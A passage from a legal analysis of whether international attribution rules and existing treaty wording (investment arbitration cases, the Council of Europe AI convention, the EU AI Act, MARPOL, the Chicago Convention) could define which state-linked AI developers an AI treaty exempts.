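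In *EDF Services Limited v. Republic of Romania* (ICSID, 2009), a Jersey company had sold duty-free goods at Romanian airports and on aircraft through joint ventures with state-owned companies. The state-owned companies refused to renew the agreements, and the Jersey company sought more than $130 million. The tribunal dismissed all its claims (Investment Treaty News, 2009). The dismissal does not show that the refusal was private, because a claim also fails if the conduct is the state's but breaches no obligation.

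*EDF* is more useful on the status of state-owned companies. It held that a state-owned corporation with its own legal personality is not a state organ, and the *Tulip* tribunal relied on that holding. Alyoshin, Mazurenko and Yavnych (2026), in *Investment Treaty Arbitration*, group *EDF* with *Jan de Nul* and *Hamester*, where the tribunals treated the conduct as commercial and did not apply Article 5.

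### Do economic disputes require less control?

All these cases applied, or could have applied, a test that the International Court of Justice developed for armed groups. Governments control companies in other ways, such as appointing directors, approving budgets and voting at shareholders' meetings. A lawyer might therefore argue that the test for companies should be easier to meet.

The tribunal in *Bayindir v. Pakistan* (2009) gave this argument some support. Bayindir, a Turkish company, had a contract to build a motorway between Islamabad and Peshawar for the National Highway Authority. The authority is a government agency, so its tie to the state did not depend on shares. After years of argument over delays, Bayindir lost the project and accused Pakistan of conspiring to expel it. The tribunal found no bad-faith conspiracy and dismissed the claim (Vis-Dunbar, 2009, *Claim by Turkish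 investor against Pakistan over highway project dismissed*).

To decide attribution, the *Bayindir* tribunal asked the usual question of whether the state had directed or controlled the conduct behind the alleged breach. It added that an investment dispute might not require the same level of control as a case about foreign armed intervention or international crimes.

That remark is hard to reconcile with the Bosnian Genocide judgment, which applies the same attribution rules to every kind of wrongful act unless states have agreed otherwise. Later tribunals have still repeated it. In *Oschadbank v. Russia*, a claim by a Ukrainian bank, the tribunal accepted that the standard may differ in investment cases. But according to Alyoshin and colleagues, it decided the case on orthodox grounds and did not apply a distinctly lower threshold.

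Alyoshin and colleagues propose keeping one legal test but allowing different kinds of proof. For acts in a war, a claimant would typically need evidence of operational orders. For a particular company transaction, full state ownership, ministers on the board and binding policy directives could together show that the company had no real choice. This approach is more convincing because it explains why evidence about a company's governance matters without making the state responsible for everything the company does.

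Tribunals also disagree about whether the state must control the company as a whole. The tribunals in *Gavrilović v. Croatia* and *White Industries* required both general control of the company and specific control of the act. Alyoshin and colleagues argue that general control is only evidence from which a tribunal may infer specific control.

This matters when a private AI developer trains one model under close government supervision. The state does not control the company, so under the stricter formula the claimant could not rely on control, however closely officials supervised the training run, and would have to rely on instructions or direction. The wording of Article 8 favours Alyoshin and colleagues' view, since it refers to control of a person or group "in carrying out the conduct", which does not require control over anything else they do.

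Investment tribunals have been strict about instructions too. Alyoshin and colleagues cite *Ortiz v. Algeria* for the rule that an instruction must be a binding order from the state, not encouragement or a recommendation. Chen and colleagues also count a request. The narrower rule would weaken the argument that a developer acts for the United States when it pauses research at the National Security Agency's request.

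*Ortiz* also shows that a state may fail to control a company it owns. An Algerian ministry told a state-owned company to provide land to a foreign investor, and the company refused. The tribunal did not attribute the refusal to Algeria, because the company had acted against the ministry's instructions. Similarly, if a state-owned AI laboratory that was not a state organ defied the state's instructions, that conduct would not be attributed to the state.

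### A $200 million ceiling

A defence contract is usually a weaker tie than a controlling shareholding, because a customer has no vote at the company. In 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Google, OpenAI and xAI awards of up to $200 million each, the same ceiling as in Anthropic's two-year agreement. The ceiling does not commit the department to spending that much.

Even the full amount would have been small for Anthropic. Spread evenly, it comes to $100 million a year, less than 2% of the more than $5 billion in annualized revenue that the company announced in September 2025. The share would be much smaller for Google.

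These percentages mainly help show whether a company depends completely on one department, which is very unlikely when it has so many other customers. They are little evidence of whether the department controlled a particular training run. A $1 million contract could make a small run an act of the state if officials supervised it closely enough, while a $10 billion contract for access to finished models would not make their training an act of the state.

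The terms that Anthropic and the department fought over concerned what the military could do with Claude once it was built, so they also had little to do with training. If the company had given in, the department would have gained more freedom to use Claude but no power to decide what Anthropic trained next. When the department later removed Claude, Anthropic lost a source of income, but officials did not gain control of its research.

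Some contract terms could support attribution. For example, an agreement might require a developer to train a model with certain abilities and forbid it to release the model to anyone else. Unlike a request, those terms bind the company, so they meet the requirement in *Ortiz* for a mandatory instruction. A claimant could then argue that both the training and the decision not to release the model were acts of the state. Because Article 8 also covers volunteers, the developer could not defeat that argument just by replying that it had freely accepted the terms for a price.

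Funding alone does not make a developer's conduct attributable to the state. American subsidies did not make the contras' abuses attributable to the United States, and a research grant usually creates a much weaker tie than those subsidies did. A grant could still contain an instruction if it paid for one specified model. Licences, export controls and tax breaks likewise matter only if the state uses them to direct particular conduct.

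### A state investor at G42

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has closer ties to a government than the American developers with defence contracts. In 2025 its shareholders included Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Any conclusion about G42 drawn from the cases is an inference, since none of them concerned an AI company.

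Mubadala is also a company, so its votes at G42 are not automatically votes of the state. A claimant against the United Arab Emirates would first have to prove that Mubadala is a state organ, or that officials told it how to use its stake. The claimant in *Tulip* did not have to prove this about the shareholder, TOKI, because both sides agreed that it was a state organ.

The chairman's public office raises a similar problem. An order Sheikh Tahnoon signed as national security adviser would be an act of the state, but a vote he cast as chairman would normally be part of the company's own decision-making. Bayraktar's two posts did not persuade the *Tulip* majority that TOKI had ended the contract, although Ameli's two posts counted for more because the minutes showed his aim.

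Now suppose that G42's managers want to publish a new model for anyone to download, and the board refuses. This dispute is invented. The board's refusal could be an act of the state, depending on what evidence emerged:

| Evidence | Likely weight | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A government letter orders Mubadala's representatives to vote against publication, and their votes decide the matter | Very strong | *Foremost*, with more direct proof |
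| Minutes record that state-appointed directors blocked publication to keep the model for the country's security agencies | Strong | *Foremost* |
| Minutes record that free copies would reduce sales | Points to a private decision | *Tulip* |
| The chairman tells a newspaper that the refusal served the nation | Weak without other evidence | *Tulip* |
| Mubadala has the right to appoint directors | Weak | *White Industries* |

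The written reason may not be the real one. The *Tulip* tribunal considered whether Emlak had used the contractor's delays as a pretext and found no proof that it had. If G42's minutes mentioned lost sales but earlier messages showed an official ordering the refusal, the messages would be better evidence than the minutes. A sales forecast that appeared only after the order would also help a claimant.

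The hardest case is one in which the board kept the model secret both because it expected publication to reduce sales and because it knew the government wanted secrecy. Under *Tulip*, a genuine commercial reason makes attribution unlikely. Under the Commission's wording, the claimant would have a better chance if it could show that the board would have published the model had the state not used its stake.

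The size of the state's stake affects how it could have made the company act as it did. A majority shareholder can often replace directors who disobey it, while a minority shareholder needs other shareholders' votes or a special right, such as a veto over releases. Such a veto could explain why G42 kept a model private, but not, by itself, why it trained the model. To show that the state caused the training, a claimant would need evidence from before it began, such as a plan that state-appointed directors pushed through over the managers' objections.

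## Can rules written to assign responsibility decide who is exempt from a treaty?

A state-owner exemption in an AI treaty has to separate the state's own AI from everyone else's. The case for using the attribution rules is that they already distinguish a state's acts from private ones in international law. Courts have applied them for decades and most governments accept their core, so negotiators could refer to them in one sentence and avoid a long argument over definitions.

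### Rules made for one purpose

The most direct objection comes from the International Law Commission. It explains in its commentary that it wrote the attribution rules to settle questions of responsibility, not to define the state for all purposes.

The Commission's example was treaty-making. A foreign minister can commit the state to a treaty without producing special authorisation. A mayor cannot, but a mayor's conduct can still put the state in breach of the treaty. International law therefore defines "the state" differently for making commitments and for breaking them. An exemption would serve a third purpose, and its definition of the state need not match either of the others.

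The objection is weaker than it looks, because the Commission was describing its own work and did not forbid others to borrow from it. The Commission itself borrowed from the law of state immunity, which governs when one country's courts can hear a claim against another country. It cited a German and an English judgment on immunity to show that the police are state organs even where national law makes them independent of the executive, and simply remarked that the same principle applies to responsibility. If the law of responsibility can borrow a definition from another field, other fields can presumably borrow definitions from it.

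Still, anyone who borrows the rules to decide exemptions needs a better reason than convenience. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the overall control test when it held that logic does not require the same test for two different questions. An AI treaty would also raise several practical difficulties that the Commission had no reason to consider.

### From single acts to whole models

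Attribution rules determine whether particular acts count as a state's, but an exemption usually has to classify a developer or an AI system. Organ status is the easiest to adapt because it already classifies entities. For a private company acting on a state's instructions or under its control, the treaty would need an extra rule to classify the company or its AI system based on which acts are attributable to the state. For example, it could exempt a model if the training run that produced it was attributable to the state.

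That rule works for a model that a ministry ordered and supervised from start to finish, but many models go through several stages. Suppose a company trains a general model for its own business. A ministry then orders and supervises two weeks of further training on intelligence reports, and the company later updates the result on its own initiative. Under Article 8, the middle stage is probably an act of the state and the other two are private. The drafters would have to choose which stage counts:

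- If the stage that used the most computing power counts, the model is almost certainly private.
- If the latest stage counts, the company can end the exemption by issuing an update.
- If any stage ordered by the state counts, a ministry can exempt a commercial model by adding a fortnight's work to it.

Nothing in the law of attribution favours one of these choices over the others. The drafters would also have to address copies, because an exemption that depended only on how a model was trained would apply to every copy, including one the company sold to a bank.

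### Knowing before the training starts

Judges apply the attribution rules to past events. The massacres at Srebrenica took place in 1995, and the International Court of Justice decided in 2007 whose acts they were. An AI developer, however, needs to know before it starts a training run whether it has to report the run or keep it below a certain size. A treaty would normally bind the state, but national law would pass many of the state's duties on to developers.

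Effective control is an especially difficult test to use for exemptions because it depends on what officials do, which can change during a run. Suppose two officials approve every stage of a run for the first month, then move to other jobs, and nobody replaces them. The contract and the company's conduct haven't changed, but it is now doubtful that the state controls the run. If a tribunal later decided that control had lapsed in the second month, the company would have spent the rest of the run breaking rules that its own government had told it to ignore.

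A developer can predict its status more easily if that status depends on legislation. Before the developer buys any chips, its lawyer can check whether a statute makes it part of a ministry or gives it public powers. But if the statute only gives it public powers, Article 5 covers just the conduct in which it uses them, so the statute would not settle the status of all its work.

### When the state wants the conduct to be its own

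In the cases on effective control, the accused state denied having control, and Nicaragua and Bosnia had to prove it from the outside with whatever documents and witnesses they could find. A government seeking an exemption would instead argue that it controls the developer, and it would hold most of the evidence.

A state seeking the exemption could also produce more evidence that it controls the developer. A defence ministry might appoint a colonel to direct a training run and privately tell him to sign whatever the engineers put in front of him. The company would have little reason to object, since the exemption would free it from the treaty's duties too. Other governments might doubt the arrangement, but they would have the least access to the laboratory.

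A court can usually believe an accused state that admits it ran an operation, because the admission is against the state's interest, but the same statement proves very little when the state wants an exemption. Evidence of conduct from before anyone had the exemption in mind would be more reliable. For instance, if the United States ever claimed that it controlled the development of Claude, it would have to explain the court records of Anthropic's refusal in February 2026.

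The strict effective control test would help here because it requires a state to have used its power over the operation, not merely possessed it. Courts adopted that requirement in cases where it protected states from responsibility for other people's acts, but it would also expose many empty claims of control. The treaty would have to place the burden of proof on the state claiming the exemption, whereas in the existing cases the burden lay on the state alleging that another state was in control.

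Article 4 stops a state from disowning a body that really acts as its organ, but it does not limit the state's ability to create new organs. Where national law calls a body an organ, the Commission thought that "no difficulty will arise". This is sensible for assigning responsibility, because a state that accepts more responsibility than it has to does not harm other states. But if a treaty exempted state organs, a parliament could pass a short law declaring every large AI company an organ, and each company would be one on the wording of Article 4(2).

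Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which contains the general rules on treaties, a state may not rely on its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. This seems to prevent a state from exempting a company by making it an organ under internal law. But the state would reply that if the treaty exempts organs and the company is now an organ, there is no breach to justify. Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility uses internal law to identify organs, and the International Law Commission accepted that internal law counts where an international rule makes it relevant.

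### What good faith can do

States' duty to interpret and perform treaties in good faith is a better answer. The International Court of Justice considered a comparable attempt to create a protected status in Equatorial Guinea's case against France (*Judgment of 11 December 2020*).

French investigators searched a building at 42 avenue Foch in Paris on 28 September and 3 October 2011 and seized luxury cars belonging to Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, the son of Equatorial Guinea's president. On 4 October the country's embassy told France that it had used the building for its diplomatic mission for a number of years but had never formally mentioned this. Paper signs identifying the building as embassy premises went up the same day. France rejected the claim a week later.

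The Court held that the building had never become diplomatic premises. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a state cannot impose that status on a building if the host state objects in time and its objection is neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. Otherwise the host would have to protect the building against its will and would be exposed to misuse of diplomatic privileges. The Court also recalled that a state must use any discretion a treaty gives it "reasonably and in good faith". The Court was discussing France's power to object, but the principle is general and should also apply to a power to designate exempt developers.

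By analogy, a state would have trouble defending an exemption for a laboratory that it declared a state organ the day after inspectors asked to visit. It would have the same trouble if a new law renamed a company as a government agency but left its owners, managers and customers in place.

But Equatorial Guinea lost because France was entitled to object and did so, and the Court did not need to find bad faith. An AI treaty that gave other parties no right to object would lack that safeguard. A good-faith requirement would also do little to stop a state from exempting a laboratory by really taking it over. If a government bought a laboratory, put its staff on the public payroll and ran it from a ministry, the laboratory would truly be part of the state, even if the government's only motive was to avoid inspections. A tribunal could refuse to recognise a sham, but it could limit how much of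 the AI industry a state may nationalise and exempt only if the treaty's text or purpose supported such a limit.

### Two state-owned companies that sued as private investors

The best evidence that attribution tests can decide a party's status comes from investment arbitration. Under Article 25(1) of the ICSID Convention, tribunals hear disputes between a state and a national of another state, not disputes between two states. A government sued by a foreign state-owned company can therefore argue that the company is really the foreign state and so cannot bring the claim.

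In 1972, Aron Broches, ICSID's first secretary-general and one of the convention's main drafters, proposed that a state-owned company be allowed to sue unless it is "acting as an agent for the government" or "discharging an essentially governmental function".

The tribunal in *CSOB v. Slovakia* applied this test in ICSID's *Decision of the Tribunal on Objections to Jurisdiction* (1999). CSOB was a Czech commercial bank in which the Czech Republic owned more than 65% of the shares and Slovakia about 24%. After Czechoslovakia broke up, the two countries' finance ministries agreed in December 1993 to help the bank get rid of its bad loans and prepare for privatisation. Each country set up a company to take over some of the loans, and CSOB lent the companies the money to pay for them. The bank later claimed that Slovakia had broken a promise to cover the Slovak company's losses.

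Slovakia objected that CSOB was an agent of the Czech state. The tribunal accepted that the bank had acted for the state in foreign trade and international banking for much of its existence, and that state control had obliged it to do what the state wanted. But it held that the nature of the bank's activities mattered, not their purpose, so lending money was commercial even when it served government policy. Slovakia also argued that privatisation is a function of the state. The tribunal agreed that the decision to privatise was governmental, but found that a bank clearing bad loans from its books to attract private capital was doing what any private bank might do. It allowed CSOB to proceed with its claim.

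ICSID's *Decision on Jurisdiction* (2017) in *Beijing Urban Construction v. Yemen* made the link to the Articles explicit. The claimant, a construction company wholly owned by the Chinese state, had signed a contract in 2006 worth about $115 million to build a terminal at Sana'a International Airport. It alleged that in July 2009 Yemeni forces assaulted and detained its employees and kept them off the site, and that Yemen's aviation authority then moved to end the contract because the work was unfinished. Yemen blamed the company's poor performance.

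Yemen argued that the company belonged to the Chinese state in every important respect. Its board represented the state's interests, Communist Party committees monitored how it carried out national policies, and a government department regulated its foreign business. The tribunal found this account of the company's place in the Chinese economy "convincing but largely irrelevant". The company had won an open tender on commercial merit and had worked at the airport as an ordinary contractor. The tribunal found no evidence that it was acting there as China's agent or performing a Chinese governmental function, and dismissed the objection. It described the Broches factors as "the mirror image of the attribution rules in Articles 5 and 8".

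These decisions largely answer the objection about purpose. Both tribunals used tests very close to the attribution rules to decide who could bring a claim, which is a question of status rather than responsibility. They did so despite unusual incentives, since in each case the company denied its ties to the state and the government it was suing insisted on them. Yemen was also inconsistent, because elsewhere in the same case it called the dispute an ordinary commercial one.

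The two cases are less helpful on the other difficulties. In both, the parties had agreed on the Broches test, so neither tribunal had to defend using it. The *Beijing Urban Construction* tribunal also avoided classifying the company in general. It asked what the company was doing "in the particular instance", a phrase from Article 5, so the same company might fail the test in a dispute over a different project. In effect, the tribunal decided the company's status by examining its conduct, and it did so eight years after the events.

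The reasoning in *CSOB* would probably not help a government that wanted to exempt a national AI champion. If the nature of an activity counts and its purpose does not, a private laboratory that trains a model to serve national policy is still doing what its commercial rivals do. A critic might reply that purpose should matter more for an exemption meant to protect national security. In a later case, Yemen's lawyers cited similar criticism that the *CSOB* tribunal had ignored the real purpose of the bank's activities and had let the bank sue despite finding that it had acted as a state agent. The tribunal in that case did not discuss these points in detail. It said that what mattered about *CSOB* was its attention to the specific context.

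World Trade Organization (WTO) law provides another example. In 2011 the WTO Appellate Body had to decide when a company is a "public body" whose loans or goods count as a government subsidy. China argued that the term should follow Article 5. The Appellate Body rejected a test based on government control alone in favour of one based on governmental authority. But a dissenting member in a later case, quoted in the Appellate Body's 2019 report, called that definition "the original mistake".

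### When the clause is silent

An AI treaty might exempt "AI systems developed or operated by a Party" without defining when a system counts as developed by a Party. A tribunal would then interpret the phrase under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 31(3)(c), the tribunal must also take into account "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties".

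The WTO Appellate Body divided this sentence into three conditions, which would apply in the same way to an AI treaty. One is that there must be a rule of international law. Customary rules qualify, so the Articles need not be a treaty. Another is that the rule must apply between the parties, and the Articles meet this condition only as far as they reflect custom. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice accepted that Articles 4 and 8 reflect custom but left the question open for the other attribution rules. An argument based on Article 5 would therefore be less secure. The United States told the Appellate Body that the customary status of the detailed rules in Articles 5 to 8 was still contested, although the Court had accepted Article 8 as custom four years earlier.

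The remaining condition is relevance, which the Appellate Body took to mean that the rule and the treaty term must concern the same subject matter. Much would depend on the wording of the exemption:

| Wording of the exemption | How relevant are the attribution rules? |
|---|---|
| Systems "developed by a Party" | Very relevant, because the words ask whose conduct the development was |
| Systems "developed by organs of a Party" | Very relevant, but mainly Article 4 |
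| Systems "owned by a Party" | Less relevant, because ownership is mostly a matter of property and company law |
| Systems "used for national security" | Hardly relevant, because the words concern a purpose and not an actor |

These ratings are inferences. Even a very relevant rule would not necessarily decide the case, because a tribunal has to take it into account along with everything else in Article 31. If the treaty's preamble stressed that inspectors should see as many large training runs as possible, the tribunal might read "developed by a Party" more narrowly than Article 8 suggests and exempt only what officials had developed themselves.

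The parties could also disagree about what a treaty's silence on a point means. In the avenue Foch case, Equatorial Guinea argued that it did not need the host's consent for its choice of embassy buildings, because the diplomatic convention expressly requires consent only for some offices outside the capital. The Court rejected this reading because it did not fit the convention's object and purpose. A developer could argue that a treaty which does not mention control must exempt every company with a government contract, but that argument could fail for the same reason.

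### A treaty with its own test

Negotiators can avoid this uncertainty by writing a definition into the treaty. Under Article 55, the Articles do not apply where special rules of international law govern the same matter. The Commission considered the case of a treaty that imposes obligations on a state but defines "the State" in a way that produces different results from the ordinary attribution rules.

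The Commission's example was the UN Convention against Torture, which covers torture only if a public official, or someone else acting in an official capacity, commits it, instigates it, or gives "consent or acquiescence". The Commission thought this definition was probably narrower than the attribution rules. In one respect it looks wider, because a state is not normally responsible for private conduct merely because an official tolerated it. States can draw the line between state and private conduct differently in a treaty if they do so expressly.

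An AI treaty could therefore exempt only laboratories that belong to a ministry, or every company in which a state owns more than half the shares, regardless of whether the attribution rules would treat their conduct as the state's. The drafters may not need Article 55 for this, because an exemption is a primary rule and the Articles deal with secondary ones. Article 55 becomes important if the same definition also determines when the state is responsible for a developer's conduct.

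The drafters should say whether they intend a definition that exempts a company to also make the company's acts attributable to the state. Suppose a treaty exempts companies with majority state ownership from inspections but still forbids everyone to release models that help people make biological weapons. If a company that is 60% state-owned releases such a model, the definition exempts it from inspections but does not obviously make the release an act of the state. The ordinary attribution rules would still apply to the release unless the treaty displaced them.

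### Strict tests make narrow exemptions

A looser test of control makes it easier for a victim to hold a state responsible, but it also makes it easier for a state to bring a developer under an exemption.

A hypothetical country has ten AI laboratories. One is part of a ministry. Two are private, but each has trained one model under close official supervision. Four take public money and agree their research plans with officials, and the last three have no ties to the government. Under the effective control test, an exemption based on attribution would cover the ministry's laboratory and the two supervised models. Under the overall control test, it could also cover everything the four publicly funded laboratories do, if a tribunal accepted that test for companies. A foreign government whose citizens were harmed by one of those four would prefer overall control when claiming compensation and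 effective control when asking for an inspection.

The arguments for and against the overall control test therefore do not apply directly to treaty exemptions. The International Court of Justice rejected this looser test because it would make states responsible for acts they had not directed, but an exemption reduces a state's duties. Antonio Cassese defended the test partly because states can evade responsibility by acting through groups they support. Using it to decide exemptions would make evasion easier, since a government could shield a laboratory from inspectors by funding it and joining its planning meetings.

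In the WTO dispute, classing a company as public brings its dealings within the rules on subsidies. According to a critique carried by WITA, an American trade association, the Appellate Body's stricter definition leaves out many state-owned enterprises and makes it harder for other countries to counteract subsidies. Under a state-owner exemption, the same definition would have the opposite effect, because the enterprises it left out would remain bound by the treaty.

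*Attribution in International Law* (Durkee, 2024) describes the Commission's rules as underinclusive and beginning to appear outdated, at a time when governments are outsourcing some public functions and gathering power in state-owned enterprises. The rules' failure to capture many links between states and companies is a serious defect for victims, but an advantage for negotiators who want as few exempt developers as possible.

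A strict test could have the unwelcome effect of encouraging governments to nationalise private laboratories. Funding or advising a laboratory would not exempt it, but making it a state organ would exempt all of its work, not just the supervised runs. Most governments would probably find inspections easier to accept than the expense and disruption of nationalising a large AI company, but one that badly wanted to keep a small laboratory's work secret might take it over.

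## How do existing treaties mark out a state's own activities?

Negotiators who want an AI treaty to have its own definition of a state's own activities can borrow from plenty of existing wording. Different wordings use different tests, such as who owns a thing, what it is used for, or on whose behalf a company acts. These tests can be compared in a hypothetical case where a private company trains a general-purpose model and keeps ownership of it. A defence ministry runs one copy on its own computers to analyse intelligence reports, and the public uses another copy as a chatbot.

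### Acting on behalf of a public authority

The closest existing treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted in May 2024. Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, reproduces the text. Article 3 sets these rules on scope:

- Each party must apply the convention to AI activities by "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf".
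- For other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" but can choose how. It may apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take other appropriate measures, and it must declare its choice.
- A party need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and its democratic institutions.
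- Matters relating to national defence fall outside the convention altogether.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also outside, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A tie to the state therefore brings a company under the convention's full duties, whereas a state-owner exemption would free it from them. A company that wanted fewer duties would deny acting for the government. The exceptions for security and defence depend on the subject of the activity. According to the explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024), the security exception applies whatever entity carries out the activity, but only as far as the activity relates to national security. The convention still covers ordinary police work and the other uses of a dual-use system.

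In the invented case, the defence ministry's copy falls outside the convention. The chatbot falls under the rule for other private actors, which is stricter in some countries than in others. The Dutch government's official record of the treaty, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, includes three declarations on this point. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. If a benefits office also hired the company to assess claims with the model, the convention would apply in full to that work. The same model could fall under three different rules, none of which depends on who owns it.

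### Does "on their behalf" follow the Articles?

The explanatory report takes its definition of a public authority from a 1984 Council of Europe recommendation on public liability and does not cite the Articles for it. The definition covers public bodies at every level and "any private person when exercising prerogatives of official authority". A company exercising official powers is therefore a public authority itself. Article 5 instead treats it as a separate actor whose conduct the state must answer for, but the practical result is much the same.

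The report says that "on their behalf" covers activities that public authorities delegate to private actors or direct them to carry out. Its examples include work under a contract with a public authority, private provision of public services, and public procurement. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the phrase corresponds to Articles 5 and 8, though she concedes that the difference in wording creates some ambiguity.

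Delegation resembles Article 5, and direction resembles Article 8. The comparison is weakest for procurement. Under the Articles, a contract to supply a government is not enough by itself to make the supplier's conduct the state's. If everyone who sells to a public authority acts on its behalf, the convention's full duties apply to many companies that the Articles would treat as private. A narrower reading would treat contracts only as examples of how an authority delegates or directs. Under that reading, a company that sold a finished model to a city council would not be acting on the council's behalf. The report's wording allows both readings, and by its own terms the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention.

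Stoyanova's account is also narrower than Article 8 because she describes the private companies in this group as linked to the state by delegation or control "that implies the exercise of public powers". Article 8 does not require the exercise of public powers, and the explanatory report does not require it for direction either, so the wider reading is better.

### From one rule for everyone to two

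Early drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention did not distinguish between public and private actors. A January 2023 draft applied to AI activities by both, according to *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI*, a commentary on the AI-Regulation website. It already excluded systems used for national defence. In July, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dropped the reference to public and private actors but still did not distinguish between them.

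The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out the three versions negotiators had before them by December. Option A kept a single rule. Options B and C separated public authorities and "entities acting on their behalf" from other private entities, for which a state would only have to take appropriate steps or address the risks progressively. The final text is closest to Option B. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

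The security exception widened over the same period. Three of the four December proposals covered only "essential" national security interests. The adopted text omits "essential" and requires only that an activity be "related to" protecting national security interests.

Nobody outside the negotiations can say for certain why the wording changed. The drafting group met in confidence, and the secretariat told Stoyanova in April 2025 that the preparatory works, including states' positions, were not public. A lawyer arguing that the drafters meant to copy the Articles, or to depart from them, would have to rely mostly on the published texts.

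The convention is also not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, which signed in September 2024. Only the European Union, which is not a member state, had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

### Exclusive purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, so it directly binds people and companies in the member states. Under Article 2(3), it does not apply to AI systems to the extent that someone markets, puts into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The exclusion therefore covers state laboratories and private companies alike, and a lawyer can apply it without using the attribution rules.

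The Act excludes the defence ministry's use of its copy but covers the chatbot. Because the exclusion applies only "in so far" as the purpose is military, neither copy affects the other's status. Under Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, if the company marketed a single system to both the ministry and the public, it would have to comply with the Act for that system. If the ministry lent its copy to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act would cover that use too.

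It is unclear whether the exclusion in Article 2(3) covers general-purpose models, the underlying technology on which AI systems run. The article mentions only AI systems, and the Act imposes separate duties on companies that market models. The company in the example clearly has those duties, because it offers its model to the public. A developer that supplied a model only to a defence ministry would have to argue that the exclusion extends to models. That argument would probably succeed, because it would be odd to exclude a military system but regulate the model inside it.

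An exclusive-purpose test is harder to abuse than a control test. A government that wanted to shelter a commercial developer could stage official supervision of a training run to pass a control test, but it could not easily hide a public chatbot with millions of users. An exclusive-purpose test is hard to apply at the start of a training run, however, because the developer often does not know who will use the model, and a purpose that is exclusively military at first may change within months.

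### Ships, aircraft, sovereign acts, space and chemical weapons

Older treaties mark out a state's own activities differently. MARPOL is the main convention on pollution from ships, and the Chicago Convention is the basic treaty on civil aviation. The UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities sets out when a state is immune from claims in another country's courts. The table also includes the Outer Space Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither of which exempts a state's own activities.

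| Treaty | Key words | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| MARPOL (1973), Article 3(3) | "used, for the time being, only on government non-commercial service" | Whether a state owns or operates the ship, and what service the ship is on now |
| Chicago Convention (1944), Article 3 | "used in military, customs and police services" | Which service uses the aircraft |
| UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities (2004), Article 2 | "actually performing acts in the exercise of sovereign authority" | What the agency or other entity is doing |
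| Outer Space Treaty (1967), Article VI | "national activities in outer space" | Which country the activity belongs to |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article I | "never under any circumstances" | What the chemical is for, whoever owns it |

**Ships.** MARPOL exempts warships, naval auxiliaries and other ships that meet both conditions in the table. A state-owned tanker carrying oil for sale fails the second condition, while a privately owned ship that a navy operates to carry its own supplies can meet both. The state must still take measures to ensure that exempt ships operate consistently with MARPOL as far as is reasonable and practicable. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea uses almost the same words to exempt government ships from its environmental rules.

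The phrase "only on government non-commercial service" works for ships because a ship is one object on one voyage. An AI model can run as thousands of copies at once, for different users. If the whole model counted as the ship, a company that sold one chatbot subscription would end the exemption for a ministry using the same model. If each copy counted separately, the ministry's copy would be exempt, since the ministry operates it for a non-commercial purpose, and the chatbot would not. Drafters who borrowed the phrase would need to specify that each copy counts separately. They would also need a rule for a single copy on a company's servers that answers officials and the public at about the same time, because that copy is not "only" on government service.

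Inspectors would also find it harder to check whether a copy of a model is military than whether a ship is. Under the law of the sea, a warship must carry external marks and have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. A military copy of a model may look the same as a civilian one.

The Chicago Convention applies to civil aircraft and not to state aircraft. An aircraft's status depends on the service it is used for, so a jet that a state-owned airline flies for paying passengers is civil, while a private aircraft that an air force hires to carry troops is probably a state aircraft. Under the same test, the defence ministry's copy would be exempt and the chatbot would not. A benefits office's copy would be doubtful, because paying benefits is not one of the three services listed in Article 3 (military, customs and police), and lawyers disagree about whether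 that list is complete.

State aircraft also face a restriction, because they may not fly over or land in another country without its special authorisation. An AI treaty could similarly restrict exempt models, for instance by forbidding their sale or export. This would give governments a reason not to claim the exemption for every company they favoured.

**Sovereign acts.** The UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities treats agencies and "other entities" as the state only to the extent that they are entitled to exercise sovereign authority and are doing so. This test is very close to Article 5. A commercial bank that a government has entrusted with issuing import licences can qualify, for example, but only for that work. The ministry's intelligence analysis would count as a sovereign act, but the company's training and sale of the model almost certainly would not, even though one of its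 customers is a ministry. Of the table's three tests for exempting state activity, this one helps private developers the least.

**Space.** Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states bear international responsibility for national activities in space, whether government agencies or private entities carry them out. Private activities need a state's "authorization and continuing supervision". Nobody has to prove that the state instructed or controlled the company. Under an AI treaty on this model, the state would be responsible for both copies and the training run behind them, regardless of any tie to the ministry. It would be harder to decide which state was responsible, because the Outer Space Treaty does not define a national activity. If an American company trained a model in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the training might be a national activity of both the United States and the United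 Arab Emirates.

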